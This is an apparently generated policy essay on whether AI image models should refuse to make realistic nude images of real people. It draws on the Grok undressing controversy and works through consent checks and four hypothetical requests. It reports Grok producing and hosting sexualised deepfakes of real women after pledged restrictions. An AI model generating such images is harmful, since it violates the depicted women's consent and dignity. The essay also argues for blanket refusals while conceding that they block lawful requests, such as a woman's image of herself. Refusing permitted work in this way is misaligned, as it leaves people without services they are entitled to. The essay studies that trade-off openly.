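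On 9 January, Grok told users that only paying subscribers could generate images, but subscribers could still undress women, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) points out. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two restrictions that followed on 14 January. The ban on editing real people into revealing clothing applied to Grok's X account everywhere, but Grok would stop generating such pictures only where they were illegal. The second restriction is much harder to apply because Grok must know the user's location and the local law.

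Over the next two days, Reuters reporters still received sexualised images for most of their prompts. Months later, Grok's website was hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, which the companies removed after enquiries, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A system that cannot reliably refuse to undress real people would not become more reliable if it also had to judge consent, so these failures do not support judging each request individually.

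### Objections to refusing everyone

The woman in request A has the strongest complaint about a blanket refusal. If she is telling the truth, she wants a picture of her own body and section 66E does not apply, but the model refuses her because other people upload photographs of their flatmates. Most of those people would fail a live check, so a large provider that could afford to build one and chooses not to has less excuse for refusing her than a small company does.

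The model refuses request A mainly because the photograph may show somebody else. Some critics would call this paternalistic, but paternalism means restricting someone for their own good. The criticism would be fairer if the requester had passed a live check and the provider still refused because it thought she might regret the picture.

Artists also object that refusing every such image is censorship. Elon Musk called attempts to stop non-consensual sexual images an "excuse for censorship", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports. This argument is weak when someone requests a nude image of a stranger, since the requester can express almost any opinion about her without one. It is stronger for request D, where the artist is commenting on someone in power. Free-speech law restrains governments and does not generally oblige a company to make an image, but if a few companies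 supply most image tools, their shared rules will limit what many artists can make.

Human reviewers could consider exceptions for art that the model cannot safely grant in a chat. Google's policy allows exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses, according to *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI may also approve otherwise prohibited uses for specific partners, under conditions. A reviewer could telephone the artist's gallery, but in the EU that check would not be enough for a photorealistic nude of a politician, because the ban there has no exception for satire.

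Categorical refusal is also stricter than the law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, within the bounds of the law. A model that turns away a husband whose wife did consent refuses a lawful request. The developer can answer that it, like the law, requires consent, and that it refuses only because it cannot verify that consent was given. It can show that this is the real reason by changing the rule when verification becomes possible. If it would still refuse then, it has a policy against sexual content, which a company may adopt but should not present as obedience to the law. The model should likewise tell the husband that it does not make such images, rather than that his request is illegal.

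Another worry is that software enforces rules too well. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They also cite research suggesting that if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR, rules that are rarely enforced could have effects legislators never intended. They conclude that AI systems should probably not obey many laws perfectly.

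Some leniency about speeding makes sense because a driver may be rushing to a hospital, and driving slightly too fast on an empty road usually hurts nobody. A man who wants a nude of his colleague has no comparable emergency, and any leniency would harm her. A refusal is also much milder than police enforcement, since he gets no fine or criminal record and can still draw her himself.

The worry is more serious here than for traffic law in one respect, because a categorical refusal goes beyond perfect enforcement and blocks lawful pictures as well as criminal ones. It also makes the same mistake for everyone. A classifier that mistakes mastectomy scars for sexual content affects every patient who uses the service, whereas a police officer who misjudges a driver's speed affects one driver. Users therefore need a way to appeal to a person. The reviewer can correct a mistake about what the picture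 shows, but cannot establish whether the woman in it consented without contacting her.

### Alternatives to refusal

Warning users that non-consensual images are illegal, and then accepting their claims of consent, cannot replace refusal. In the example of 10,000 requests, the warning would have to deter all but 38 of the 5,600 people who falsely claim consent, or more than 99% of them. A warning that deterred half would still leave 2,800 non-consensual images. A provider can include the warning in its refusal.

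Asking how the colleague agreed would not help much either, because a dishonest man can invent the conversation. Questions are more useful when the request is ambiguous. Someone who asks for "a summer version" of a portrait may want a sunhat or a bikini, and the model can ask which before deciding whether the rule applies.

The model can instead offer a fully clothed picture of the real person or, if the service allows sexual content, a realistic nude of an invented adult. It should generate the invented adult from scratch, because changing only the face in an uploaded photograph could leave a recognisable body, tattoo or bedroom. A man who only wants an erotic picture loses little by accepting the invented nude, but a man who wants a sexual picture of his colleague will refuse it, and so will a husband whose wife asked for a picture of herself.

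An exception for consent records would serve that husband, but the threshold creates a problem for it. In the earlier example of such a check, about 49 of 887 completed records were worthless, mostly because frightened women had agreed under pressure. That is 5.5%, well above 2%, so a developer who takes the ratio of 50 literally would have to refuse even with a record. The exception passes only if a non-consensual image does less than about 17 times as much harm as a consensual one does good:

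838 ÷ 49 ≈ 17

There is still a good case for the exception. The benefit is larger than in the earlier calculation because the picture may also matter to the woman, for instance as part of her work. More importantly, the provider has asked her. When she is absent, the model has to estimate what she wants, so it is reasonable to be very cautious. Once she has confirmed in private that she wants the picture, refusing because 5% of other women were under pressure gives her own answer almost no weight. The provider should still refuse if there are signs that she is under pressure. A provider that cannot run the check well should keep the categorical refusal.

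### The rule applied to requests A to D

In request A, the model should decline to make the realistic nude in an ordinary chat, even though the user may well be the person in the photograph. It can offer a drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph, and direct her to a consent procedure if the provider has one.

The model should refuse request B because the colleague is real and the picture would be a nude. The man's statement that she agreed does not change the answer. If there is a consent procedure, he can use it too, but only the colleague can complete it.

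The rule does not cover Request C at first, because the requester asked for an invented woman. If the result happens to look like an actress, the model should discard it and draw someone else. If he then asks for the actress's hairstyle, jaw and the mole above her lip, he is asking for an image of a real person and the model should refuse.

In request D, the model should refuse the photorealistic nude and offer an ink caricature. The artist may reply that the joke depends on the picture looking real, and that a court might accept this as a reasonable excuse. Both points may be right, and the artist loses more from the refusal than most requesters do. But if the model made an exception for satire, the man in request B could call his picture of his colleague satire. A photorealistic nude of the head of government could also circulate without the artist's name or explanation.
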